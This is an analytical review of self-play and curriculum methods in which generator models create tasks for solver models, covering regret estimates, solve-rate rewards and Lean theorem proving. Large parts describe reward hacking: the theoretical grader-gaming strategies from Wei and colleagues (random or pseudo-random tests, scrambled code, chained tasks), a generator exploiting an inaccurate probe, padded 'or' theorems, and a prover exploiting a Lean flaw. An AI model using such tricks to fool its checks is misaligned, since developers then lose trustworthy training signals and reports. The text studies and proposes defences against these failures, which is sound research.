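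A generator that maximises regret always prefers the T-mazes, even if the solver can't solve any ordinary maze. Once the solver guesses evenly, it can learn nothing more from the T-mazes, but it continues to train only on them. Because its worst regret is already as low as possible, it counts as a minimax regret policy whether or not it can solve ordinary mazes. PAIRED's theorem about solving every solvable level doesn't apply, because no single policy succeeds in both T-mazes.

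This failure occurred even though Beukman and colleagues gave their methods the exact regret for every level, so a poor estimate didn't cause it. Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It first trains on the levels with the highest regret, as usual. After a fixed amount of training, it sets those levels aside, along with any that the solver can't tell apart from them at any point in an attempt. It then trains on the highest-regret levels among the rest, and updates the solver only in situations that the solver can distinguish from those in the earlier levels. In theory, each stage leaves performance on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst regret among the remaining levels.

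They compared ReMiDi with a version of Prioritized Level Replay that selected levels by exact regret. When both T-mazes and ordinary mazes were available, the replay method trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set. In another experiment, the solver could not see its surroundings in some levels. The replay method again chose these levels almost exclusively, though its solvers still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

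The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. In some levels the solver could see which lever was correct, and it earned 1 for choosing it and −1 for any other. In the rest it had to guess, and the stakes were ten times as high. Random guessing on those levels returns about −9.7 on average, while the best possible return is 10, so regret is about 19.7. Regret on the visible levels is at most 2. The replay method therefore trained almost entirely on the guessing levels, and its solver failed even when the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi's solver did just as well on the guessing levels and was perfect on the visible ones.

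The same thing happened with simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk, and in others it received a large reward or penalty depending on whether it performed an arbitrary action it had no way of knowing. On a later walking test, a four-legged robot scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after training with regret-based replay. Three other robot bodies also scored higher after ReMiDi.

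Beukman and colleagues designed all these experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They say such regret hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level and partly because rough regret estimates hide it. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse. ReMiDi also requires knowing which levels look identical to the solver. They could compute this exactly in their small environments, but it would be much harder for tasks written in free text or code.

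### Discarding levels that no attempt has solved

Mead and colleagues designed a regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), to identify harder levels than positive value loss or MaxMC do. It picks out attempts that seemed to be going well and then went badly. At each point in an attempt, they add the reward so far to the value function's prediction of the remaining reward. If the predictions are correct and the environment has no randomness, some policy could achieve the highest of these totals, so the gap between that total and the solver's expected return at the start is a lower bound on regret. MNA averages several versions of this gap over the attempt.

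This reasoning fails if the value function is too optimistic. Suppose the solver predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 as it approaches the goal, but a wall seals the goal off. The calculation gives a regret of at least 0.5, but the true regret is zero. Taking the highest total makes the error worse because it selects predictions that are too high. A generator trained on this score could learn to build impossible mazes that look promising to the solver, which is the problem regret was meant to solve.

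To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the solver has never solved. They tested this score with Prioritized Level Replay, with ACCEL and with a new generator called DEGen. DEGen fills in each part of a maze just before the solver sees it, so it can receive reward for individual parts before the whole level is complete. The table gives the share of test levels that solvers completed, averaged over eight training runs. In Sokoban, the third game, the player pushes boxes to marked squares.

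| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% | not tested |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

MNA helped most in the mazes with keys, where few random levels require the key. A trained generator helped more as these mazes grew. At 17 by 17 squares, DEGen reached 78% and replay with MNA 77%. At 21 by 21, DEGen reached 80% and replay only 43%. DEGen took about four times as long to train as the replay methods.

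In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Both scores give zero to impossible levels, which make up most random Sokoban levels, so those levels don't explain the difference. Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the solvable levels are already hard, and that a score that favors difficult levels is then less useful. They report no version of MNA without the never-solved rule, so the experiments don't show how much the rule contributed.

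The drawback of this rule is that a very hard task can look impossible. If the solver's true success rate p is 0.01, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of one success. At p = 0.001, it takes 693. In a replay system the mistake can be permanent, because a new level that scores zero won't normally be added to a full store, so the solver won't try it again. A task that needs an entirely new skill will keep scoring zero until the solver has learned that skill elsewhere.

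The rule also changes which difficulty earns the most reward. Suppose a generator is rewarded for true regret on tasks whose best return is 1. Without the rule, its reward is 1−p, so harder tasks always earn more. With the rule and n attempts per task, its average reward is (1−p)[1−(1−p)^n], which is highest at p = 0.24 for eight attempts and at p = 0.06 for 64. Developers who want harder tasks therefore have to run more attempts per task. More attempts don't help with irreducible regret, because a solver guessing in a T-maze succeeds half the time and will almost always satisfy the rule.

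## Rewarding an intermediate solve rate

An intermediate solve rate objective gives low scores both to tasks the solver always fails and to tasks it always completes, whereas discarding tasks that no attempt has solved removes only the hardest ones. A solver learns by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that didn't, so a useful task should produce some of each. The objective also avoids the hardest part of using regret, which is estimating how well the best possible policy would do.

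### The learnability score

The learnability score p(1−p) is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. The average reward is p, so each success lies 1−p above it and each failure lies p below it, and the average squared distance is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

The variance of a task's rewards is highest at a solve rate of p = 0.5. In a simple version of GRPO, the distance between an attempt's reward and the group's mean determines how strongly that attempt changes the policy, so tasks with higher variance produce larger updates. The original GRPO also divides these distances by their standard deviation, which makes the updates about the same size for every task with mixed results and weakens this argument for preferring p = 0.5.

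*No Regrets* offers a second interpretation of p(1−p). The factor p is the solver's chance of a success it can learn from, and 1−p is how much it could still improve, so the product roughly estimates its expected improvement. This assumes that the solver could eventually succeed every time, which isn't true of predicting a coin flip.

Sampling noise does little harm to this score. If a task has true solve rate p and G attempts give a measured rate s, then s(1−s) is on average (1−1/G) times p(1−p). With eight attempts, every task's score shrinks by an eighth on average, so p = 0.5 remains the best target.

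### Do regret estimates find learnable levels?

*No Regrets* compares this score with two common regret estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss. The main setting is JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal while sensing obstacles with a laser range finder. The researchers took an agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then ran the agent on these levels again and calculated all three scores.

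MaxMC had no correlation with p(1−p) and a slight one with the success rate p itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1−p), but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as learnable ones. A curriculum based on either score would therefore spend much of its time on levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the value function causes the problem. Both scores depend on its predictions of future reward, which are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

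Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, doesn't use a value function. By default it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p). The agent trains for a while on an even mix of these and new random levels, and then the process repeats.

To test robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the small share on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those levels again. With one robot, all the methods did about equally well on average, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels, as it also did in a grid maze. With several robots on one map, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels, and Sampling For Learnability beat them all.

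The researchers also ran the same procedure with a score of 1−p, the solver's failure rate, but let it sample only solvable levels. In single-robot navigation, this did as well as p(1−p). Without the restriction, it did badly because it chose unsolvable levels. The factor p apparently served mainly to exclude unsolvable levels here, and a reliable solvability check could do that instead.

The researchers limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. That rules out coin flips but not Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes, which are deterministic but get the highest possible score when the solver has to guess. Sampling For Learnability would pick such levels only when they turned up at random, whereas a trained generator could learn to produce them.

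### Three rewards for trained generators

Absolute Zero does train its generator. Zhao and colleagues estimate the solve rate s from eight attempts and set the reward to

r(s) = 1−s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

Harder tasks earn more, as long as the solver succeeds at least once.

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward for their bug-planting system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR). The generator earns −1 for a bug that fails the consistency checks. For a valid bug it earns

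r(s) = 1 − (1+a)s if 0 < s < 1, and −a if s = 0 or s = 1.

They set a to 0.8 and usually run eight attempts. For every value of s, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1+a and lowered by a, so the two rewards rank valid tasks in the same order. The value of a only affects how the reward for a valid bug that is too easy or too hard compares with the reward for a broken one.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a flat reward instead. The generator receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. Its reward is 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree with the most common answer, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. As in R-Zero, agreement stands in for correctness because there is no answer key.

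For programming problems, the generator instead writes five unit tests along with each problem and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. This measures how many tests one attempt passes, not how often the solver succeeds. If one test is wrong, the generator earns the reward even when the solver's program is correct, because the program fails that test and passes the other four.

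Generators make this kind of mistake even without a reward for it. One coding puzzle that Wolf and colleagues print, written by their untrained generator, calls for a function that turns numbers into lists of binary digits. According to the hint, 0 should give a list containing 0, but the generator's own program returns an empty list. A solver that follows the hint passes four of the five hidden tests. Wolf and colleagues require all five, so the puzzle had a solve rate of zero in eight attempts. Under Chen and colleagues' programming rule, it would have earned the full reward.

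Chen and colleagues' training raised the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter models from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations and from 32% to 39.1% on programming problems. But a version that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. So about 70% of the gain on equations didn't require a reward for agreement.

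### The difficulty that earns the most

A generator's reward depends on the measured solve rate s, but the generator can only influence the true success rate p. Very hard tasks are risky under SSR's reward because the solver may fail every attempt. Wei and colleagues plot the expected reward for eight attempts and put its peak "around 0.2". They don't give a formula for the peak, but one can be derived in a few steps.

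The expression 1 − (1+a)s already equals −a at s = 1, so only s = 0 needs a correction. There the expression gives 1 but the reward is −a, which is lower by 1+a. All G attempts fail with probability (1−p)^G, and s is p on average, so the expected reward is

1 − (1+a)[p + (1−p)^G].

The constant a doesn't affect the term in square brackets, so it has no influence on the best p. That term is smallest where its derivative, 1 − G(1−p)^(G−1), is zero, which gives

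p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

The solve rate that maximizes expected reward is about 0.26 for eight attempts, 0.17 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. Absolute Zero's expected reward is 1 − [p + (1−p)^G], so it has the same target. The difference between 0.26 and "around 0.2" matters little because expected reward is fairly flat near its peak. With a = 0.8, it is 0.37 at the peak and 0.34 at p = 0.2.

The table compares the expected rewards for eight attempts. The flat reward assumes that the correct answer is known.

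| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.26 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, s(1−s) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Flat reward | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Absolute Zero | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| SSR, a = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.62 |

The learnability score and the flat reward both favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time. Absolute Zero and SSR favour harder tasks, and the tasks they reward most become even harder as the number of attempts increases, as also happens with regret under the never-solved rule.

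All four rewards depend only on how often the solver succeeds, not on why. As with the coin flip, a generator that could keep p at the target no matter how much the solver trained would earn the maximum reward forever.

### Ways to hold the target rate

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a sufficiently intelligent generator could do this. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't report a generator using any of these strategies in training.

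The most direct strategy is to write a test that randomly passes, say, 26% of submissions regardless of their content. The generator can only do this if it controls the code that grades attempts. Developers can detect such a test by running the grader repeatedly on the same submission. Two runs aren't enough, because a test that passes 26% of the time will give the same verdict twice with probability 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.62.

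SSR removes much of this freedom by restoring the repository's own test files before grading. But its generator still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and the paper lists no consistency check that compares repeated runs on the same code. Absolute Zero's gate runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. It also bans modules that make randomness easy, including random, time and hashlib. But both runs happen in one Python process, so the gate could miss output that changes only between processes, such as the order of a set of strings.

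No number of repeated runs would expose a pseudo-random test, which calculates a number from the text of the submitted code and uses it to decide the verdict. The same submission always gets the same result, but different solutions get unrelated results. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for it.

This trick works only if the grader can read the submission's text. One way to detect it is to make a harmless edit to a correct solution, such as adding a comment, and see whether the verdict changes. Keeping the generator out of the grading code, as Absolute Zero does, is safer.

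Fixed tests don't fully solve the problem when the generator can rewrite the program the solver has to repair. Wei and colleagues describe a generator that plants the random failure in the program and then scrambles the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it. The solver can't do better than leaving the code unchanged. Repeated runs would again detect true randomness but not pseudo-randomness.

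A limit on how much code the generator may change would make the scrambling harder, but SSR only sets a minimum number of changed files. It does undo the generator's changes to each file separately, and rejects the bug if no failing test then passes. A file that the generator merely scrambled should fail this check. Wei and colleagues still think it would be hard to prevent the strategy while the generator can write arbitrary code.

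A generator with far less freedom can specialise in one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust. Wei and colleagues' example is long multiplication. Whenever the solver improves, the generator adds digits until the solve rate is back at the target. The tasks are valid, solvable and deterministic, so no check of individual tasks will reject them. Developers would need a rule for the whole collection, such as a limit on the share of tasks from one family. The solver learns something from longer multiplications, so this counts as gaming only if the developers wanted broader skills.

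The generator can also reach an intermediate solve rate just by chaining several moderately hard tasks together and requiring the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each task with probability 0.7, and the results are independent, it completes a chain of four with probability 0.24. Once the solver improves to 0.9 on each task, a chain of 13 brings the probability back to 0.25.

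Developers can detect empty chains by testing the parts separately. If the success rate on the chain equals the product of the rates on its parts, the chain requires no new skill, though it may still train reliability over long jobs. Scoring each part separately removes the incentive to build chains.

Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite shortcut when they asked Absolute Zero's generator to write new programs f that used an earlier program g, hoping that difficulty would build up. The generator often returned g's output unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x), which followed the instruction without making the task harder. They suggest running the code to catch such cases but didn't try it. The combined programs brought no significant benefit.

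Wei and colleagues add that even a superintelligent generator may not be able to design the best strategies if it is unaware of its own situation. This is plausible for the pseudo-random test, which takes several deliberate steps and would be hard to find by accident. It is less reassuring for random failures and longer multiplications, because a generator could produce these by chance and reinforcement learning could then strengthen them.

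One of the prompts for SSR's generator also tells it that its bugs will serve as training data for a bug-fixing AI system, but doesn't describe the reward. Wei and colleagues don't rely on the generator's ignorance as a safeguard, and they advise against running self-play long enough for the generator to find its best strategy.

### What happened when SSR was trained

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

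When the generator was simply told to introduce a bug, it tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Benchmark scores still improved, but less than when the generator was told to remove substantial pieces of code. Mixing that prompt with one to undo past changes to the repository worked best.

The one-line bugs don't look like gaming. If they were as easy as they sound, the solver would have fixed them nearly every time, and the generator would have earned close to −0.8. A generator that responded strongly to its reward should have stopped writing them.

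Another experiment suggests that the response was weak. Wei and colleagues replaced the reward with a simpler one that gave 1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any that failed. The solver did almost as well, and they call the advantage of using the solve rate largely negligible. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy and that a single number gives too little information about what makes a bug hard.

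The formula supports the first suspicion. For a bug at the ideal p = 0.26, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.44 across sets of eight attempts, but the expected rewards at p = 0.26 and p = 0.5 differ by only 0.28.

These runs are therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe. If the reward barely moved the generator towards the right difficulty, it probably couldn't have moved it far towards fake tasks either. The benchmark gains must have come mostly from other parts of the system. One was the steady supply of new bugs, since a solver trained only on stored bugs from earlier runs did worse.

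### Replacing the solver with a probe

Measuring the solve rate is noisy and takes a lot of compute, so Wolf and colleagues replace the solver with a small classifier, or probe, while training their generator. Their method, PROPEL, begins with a batch of tasks from the untrained generator. The solver attempts each task eight times, or three times for software bugs, and the probe learns to predict the results from the activations of a frozen copy of the generator. While the generator trains, its reward is the probe's score for a valid task and −0.2 for an invalid one.

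Because the activations come from a frozen copy, the generator can raise its score only by changing the task, not by changing how it represents the task internally. Wolf and colleagues also never use the probe for the final results, which come from new attempts by the real solver.

Even an ideal mathematics problem or code puzzle can miss the target range of one to three successes in eight attempts. The chance of landing in the range is highest, at 79%, when the true success rate is about 0.23, and it falls to 36% when the rate is 0.5. The table gives the share of generated tasks that landed in the target range. For mathematics, it counts only problems on which two stronger models agreed about the answer, and for software, it counts valid bugs with at least two completed attempts.

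| Tasks and solver | Untrained generator | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3-billion-parameter solver | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter solver | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software bugs, repositories used in training | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Software bugs, new repositories | 9.8% | 19.6% |

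Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator on the real solve rate of its code puzzles. This took 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to prepare the probe, and raised the share of puzzles in the target range only to 14.0%. The share of puzzles that were valid rose from 66.5% to 90.7%, but the share of valid puzzles in the target range barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.5%. Much like SSR's generator, this one learned to write puzzles that ran but learned almost nothing about difficulty.

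With the probe, 22.0% of the valid puzzles were in the range. One likely reason is that the probe gives every valid puzzle a graded score, while the real measurement records only a hit or a miss. When about 10% of puzzles fall in the range, about 65% of groups of four contain no hit, and in those groups GRPO can learn only from differences in validity.

The probe is not very accurate, though, which gives the generator many errors to exploit. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tasks inside and outside the range, was between 59% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect of these errors is clearest for software. Before the generator was trained, the solver fixed 61.4% of its bugs on every attempt and 16.8% on none. Afterward, the solver fixed 18.4% on every attempt and 54.9% on none. The generator had mostly replaced bugs that were too easy with bugs the solver never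 fixed, and the share in the target range rose by only about five points. In new repositories, the share of bugs the solver never fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%.

Some of these unsolved bugs may still be useful, because a solver with p = 0.2 fails three attempts in a row about half the time. The software results also come from a single training run.

Wolf and colleagues tested for exploitation of the probe only with code puzzles. They collected valid puzzles that the probe had wrongly scored as useful, added others from the overused sorting topic, and trained a second probe to recognise both kinds. They then rewarded the generator with the lower of the two probes' scores. In one run with the smaller solver, 15.3% of puzzles fell in the target range, compared with 20.0% using the original probe. The most common topic made up 32% of the puzzles, about the same as before training, instead of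 74%. A simpler remedy, taking the lower score of two ordinary probes, reduced that share only to 69%.

When they rewarded only the second probe's score, the generator found a different shortcut. It avoided sorting and wrote very easy string puzzles instead. Almost all of them were valid, but the solver solved 88.6% on all eight attempts, and only 1.8% fell in the target range. The second probe had learned to recognise particular mistakes, and many useless puzzles didn't contain them.

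Puzzles in the target range aren't necessarily good training material either, and Wolf and colleagues don't report training a solver on them. In one puzzle they print as an example of that range, the function sorts a list, calculates its running totals and returns the last total. The result is just the sum of the list, as stated in the hint, but the solver reproduced the function in only two of eight attempts.

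## Needlessly complicated problems in long training runs

The puzzle about running totals seems to have been hard only because extra steps hid a simple sum. A generator that earns reward for difficulty can keep adding such steps. The best-documented case is theorem proving in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so coin flips and wrong answer keys can't explain a failure to learn. If a solver trains on thousands of correctly proved theorems and gets no better at the ones its developers care about, the generator may be choosing the wrong theorems.

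Lean's guarantee has had at least one gap. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. The main experiments below start from the same model but use Lean 4.15.0. The guarantee also covers only the proofs, so Lean will accept a correct proof of a pointless theorem, or of one whose premises contradict each other.

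### Earlier signs in Minimo and STP

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with the axioms of a small area of mathematics and a model with random weights. The model learns both to write conjectures and to prove them, and restrictions on its output ensure that every conjecture is well formed. Over five rounds the conjectures became harder, but mostly because the statements became longer and more complicated rather than mathematically deeper. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the system's library, which gained no new lemmas. Mathematicians reach deeper results by building on earlier ones, and a system that can't do this has few ways to make a theorem harder except to lengthen it.

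*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from pretrained language models and works with Lean and with Isabelle, another proof checker. The generator takes a theorem that the solver has already proved, together with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related theorem. The solver attempts it 32 times. The generator then trains on its theorems that the solver proved in one to eight of the attempts, as long as the proof used the lemma.

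Dong and Ma also needed a filter for inelegant statements. It gives each theorem the score

E = length of the shortest correct proof / length of the statement

and discards the lowest-scoring 20%. A long statement with a short proof gets a low score. One sample output in their appendix looks like the sort of theorem this should catch. For positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1, it asserts that a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and that 1/(a+b+c)² + 1/(b+c+a)² + 1/(c+a+b)² ≥ 3/4. Each fraction in the second half equals 1, so that half just says 3 ≥ 3/4. The first half simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is never below 9.

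The filter removes a fixed share of theorems, so it works best when few of them are needlessly complicated. If 80% were, and the filter ranked all of those below the rest, 75% of the theorems it kept would still be needlessly complicated.

With these safeguards, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in its training collection, while the best earlier system, which trained without generated theorems, proved 13.2%. So generated theorems were still useful despite the complicated conjectures, at least over the 48 rounds of the Lean run.

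### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues aimed to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of hard ones. They started with a large collection of statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean. They removed those that were easy for existing provers and those that a prover could disprove. They then took a random sample of 5,000 from the rest and removed the ones GPT-5 mini judged impossible, which left 3,323 targets.

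Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. One is the solver and one is the generator. The third, the Guide, judges the generator's theorems and has frozen weights during self-play. Each round goes as follows:

1. For every target the solver has not yet proved, the generator reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
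2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, and the generator trains on the product of a solve-rate reward and the Guide's score.

The solve-rate reward is Absolute Zero's, 1−s for any theorem with at least one success, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each round also earn zero. The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives a redundancy of 1 if it has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

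relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

so the maximum is 8. A complexity of 3 or 4 reduces the whole score to zero. The rubric assigns those ratings to conclusions that join several unrelated alternatives with "or".

The original model followed the Guide's output format only 55% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues first trained the Guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

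This run made more than 230 passes through the targets. STP made more proof attempts, 241 million compared with about 8 million, but over many fewer rounds. The number of rounds probably matters more for gaming, because each round updates the generator towards whatever scored well.

After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more targets than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the solver, a small model that had by then attempted many of the targets more than a thousand times. A better comparison is with the same solver trained on the targets alone, without a generator. After about 4 million attempts, that version had failed to prove 1,346 of the 3,323 targets. The full system eventually proved almost 10% of those.

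### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide's score and rewarded the generator for solve rate alone. After about 4 million attempts, the generator began to produce many more theorems that the solver could prove and train on. But more than 80% of these theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

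In one example, both generators had to write a theorem to help with the same unsolved geometry problem. Late in training, the generator with the Guide wrote a version of the problem that assumed a particular order for the side lengths. This was useful because a proof of the original has to treat different orders as separate cases. The generator without the Guide produced a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

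Bailey and colleagues document this change but don't test why "or" became so common. It probably did because it makes difficulty easy to adjust. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three. If only one of k alternatives is provable, and the solver can prove it easily but picks an alternative at random on each attempt, its solve rate is 1/k. With four alternatives the rate is 25%, close to the 26% that maximizes expected reward under 1−s with eight attempts. If the solver gets better at picking, the generator can add more alternatives.

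A generator can make a theorem more likely to be provable by joining alternatives with "or", without identifying which one is true. If each alternative has an independent 30% chance of being provable, a theorem with one conclusion has a 30% chance, while a theorem that joins eight with "or" has a 94% chance. Joining the eight with "and" would lower the chance to less than one in ten thousand. This could explain both why the generator tended to use "or" and why the supply of provable theorems grew.

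Such a theorem needn't contain any idea that is new to the solver. The solver might practise only finding the easy alternative in a long list. Some theorems with "or" are worthwhile, because splitting a problem into cases is an ordinary proof technique and a few of the targets need it. Developers could tell the difference by giving the solver each alternative as a separate theorem. If it can easily prove one of them, the others were padding.

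### How much the solver lost

The change in the theorems was dramatic, but the measured effect on the solver was small. Bailey and colleagues estimate how many targets each version would eventually prove by fitting a curve to its progress:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R(C) is the share of targets proved at least once after C attempts, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the level where the curve flattens, C_mid sets when it rises, and B sets how sharply. The table compares the versions.

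| Version | Generator sees unsolved targets | Generator's reward | Estimated final share, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Solve rate and Guide | 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Solve rate | 65.5% |
| No Guide, no targets shown | No | Solve rate | No better than without a generator |

The Guide's advantage is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. To test the estimate's stability, Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve 100 times, each time with a random half of the data, and A had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both versions' estimates vary independently by 1.1 points, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the Guide's advantage. Leaving out the last 30% of the full system's data also lowered its estimate by 1.6%. Refitting one run doesn't measure how much the result would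 change with a different random start, but Bailey and colleagues have released the targets and a script for each version, so others could measure this.

The Guide's version was also ahead at every point in training. This is some evidence that the Guide helped, though an early lead tends to last because the share of targets proved at least once can never fall. The collapse into "or" began at about 4 million attempts, so preventing it can't explain the lead before then. The Guide may have helped at first by favouring relevant theorems. Comparing how many new targets each version proved after 4 million attempts would better measure the damage from needless complexity.

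Not showing the generator the unsolved targets did much more harm. The generator still wrote many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without a generator. The fair comparison is with the second row of the table, because neither version used the Guide. The only difference was that this version's prompt asked for a theorem from a random area of mathematics.

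That change removed both the generator's information about what the solver needed to learn and the variety that came from being shown thousands of different targets. Showing the generator varied theorems unrelated to the targets would separate the two effects. *CompassPlay* doesn't separate them, because its generator is shown theorems the solver has already proved.

Bailey and colleagues have some further evidence that the targeted theorems helped. They looked at the last 300 targets the solver proved. As the solver approached its first proof of a target, it trained more and more often on theorems written for that target. Those theorems may have been stepping stones, but a solver that was simply improving in that area would also have become able to prove more of them.

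### When the solver's attempts become uniform

A solve-rate reward can also fail because the solver stops varying its attempts, as happened in the CISPO runs. Bailey and colleagues tracked this by measuring the solver's entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over possible next words or symbols and zero when it always makes the same choice.

Suppose a solver has two approaches to a theorem, and only the one it uses a quarter of the time works. On average, two of its eight attempts succeed, and the generator's reward is about 0.75. If the solver settles on one approach, all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and the generator's reward drops to zero even though the theorem is the same. With CISPO, the full system was estimated to solve about the same final share of targets as CISPO without a generator, so the generated theorems added essentially nothing.

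The algorithm that worked better trains the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solves in at most half of its attempts. This may preserve variety by not reinforcing proofs that already work most of the time. Entropy still fell slowly when the solver trained on the targets alone, but it stayed stable when the solver also trained on generated theorems. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a solver with varied attempts gives the generator a useful reward, and that the generator then supplies theorems of intermediate difficulty that help keep the attempts varied. For algorithms like CISPO, they recommend an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

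Keeping the solver's attempts varied doesn't prevent needless complexity and may even be necessary for it. If the explanation of the "or" theorems is right, a theorem that strings alternatives together with "or" has an intermediate solve rate only because the solver tries different alternatives on different attempts.

### Flaws the Guide might miss

Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rubric by inspecting theorems from a long test run, noting their flaws and telling the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The main run then produced few conclusions with "or", which showed that the Guide could suppress a flaw its rubric already named, but is much weaker evidence about flaws that didn't appear in the test run.

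Part of the rubric would be easy to get around. In logic, "A or B or C" is equivalent to "if A is false and B is false, then C". A generator could move all but one of the alternatives into the premises, leaving a single short statement with a complexity of 0 as the conclusion. The Guide might flag some premises as unnecessary, but that lowers the score by only one point out of eight.

The generator can also exploit the scoring formula, because only complexity can reduce the whole score to zero. A tidy theorem with no relevance to its target still gets 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the generator's reward before rescaling is 7/8 × 3, or about 2.6. A tidy theorem with the highest relevance that the solver proves six times in eight earns at most 2/8 × 8 = 2. Multiplying by relevance instead of adding it would remove this incentive, but it would also make the reward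 more sensitive to the Guide's mistakes about relevance.

Bailey and colleagues report neither problem, and the solver kept proving new targets. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, but it would also stay high if the generator had found a flaw the Guide couldn't detect. Developers would need evidence other than the reward, such as progress on the targets or regular human inspection of new theorems.

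Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the most helpful theorems will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to give high scores to theorems that soon led to a proof of their target. Its scores would then depend on results instead of a list of known flaws. This would need careful measurement, because a theorem can come just before a proof without having helped.

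### Why many theorems can still be a narrow set

Chen and Li (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network. A link joins two theorems only if every solver of the kind under study has similar chances of proving each. A solver's knowledge set contains the theorems it proves with at least a fixed probability p.

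A large knowledge set can still be narrow. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems, but the first solver's all lie in one dense cluster while the second's are split between two. If we add every theorem within τ links of a known one, where τ is a small whole number, the second solver's set grows much more. Chen and Li interpret the enlarged set as the theorems a solver could handle by reducing them, in τ steps of reasoning, to something it already knows. Under this account, the endless arithmetic problems or strings of alternatives a generator can write may add thousands of theorems to the knowledge set but very little to the enlarged one.

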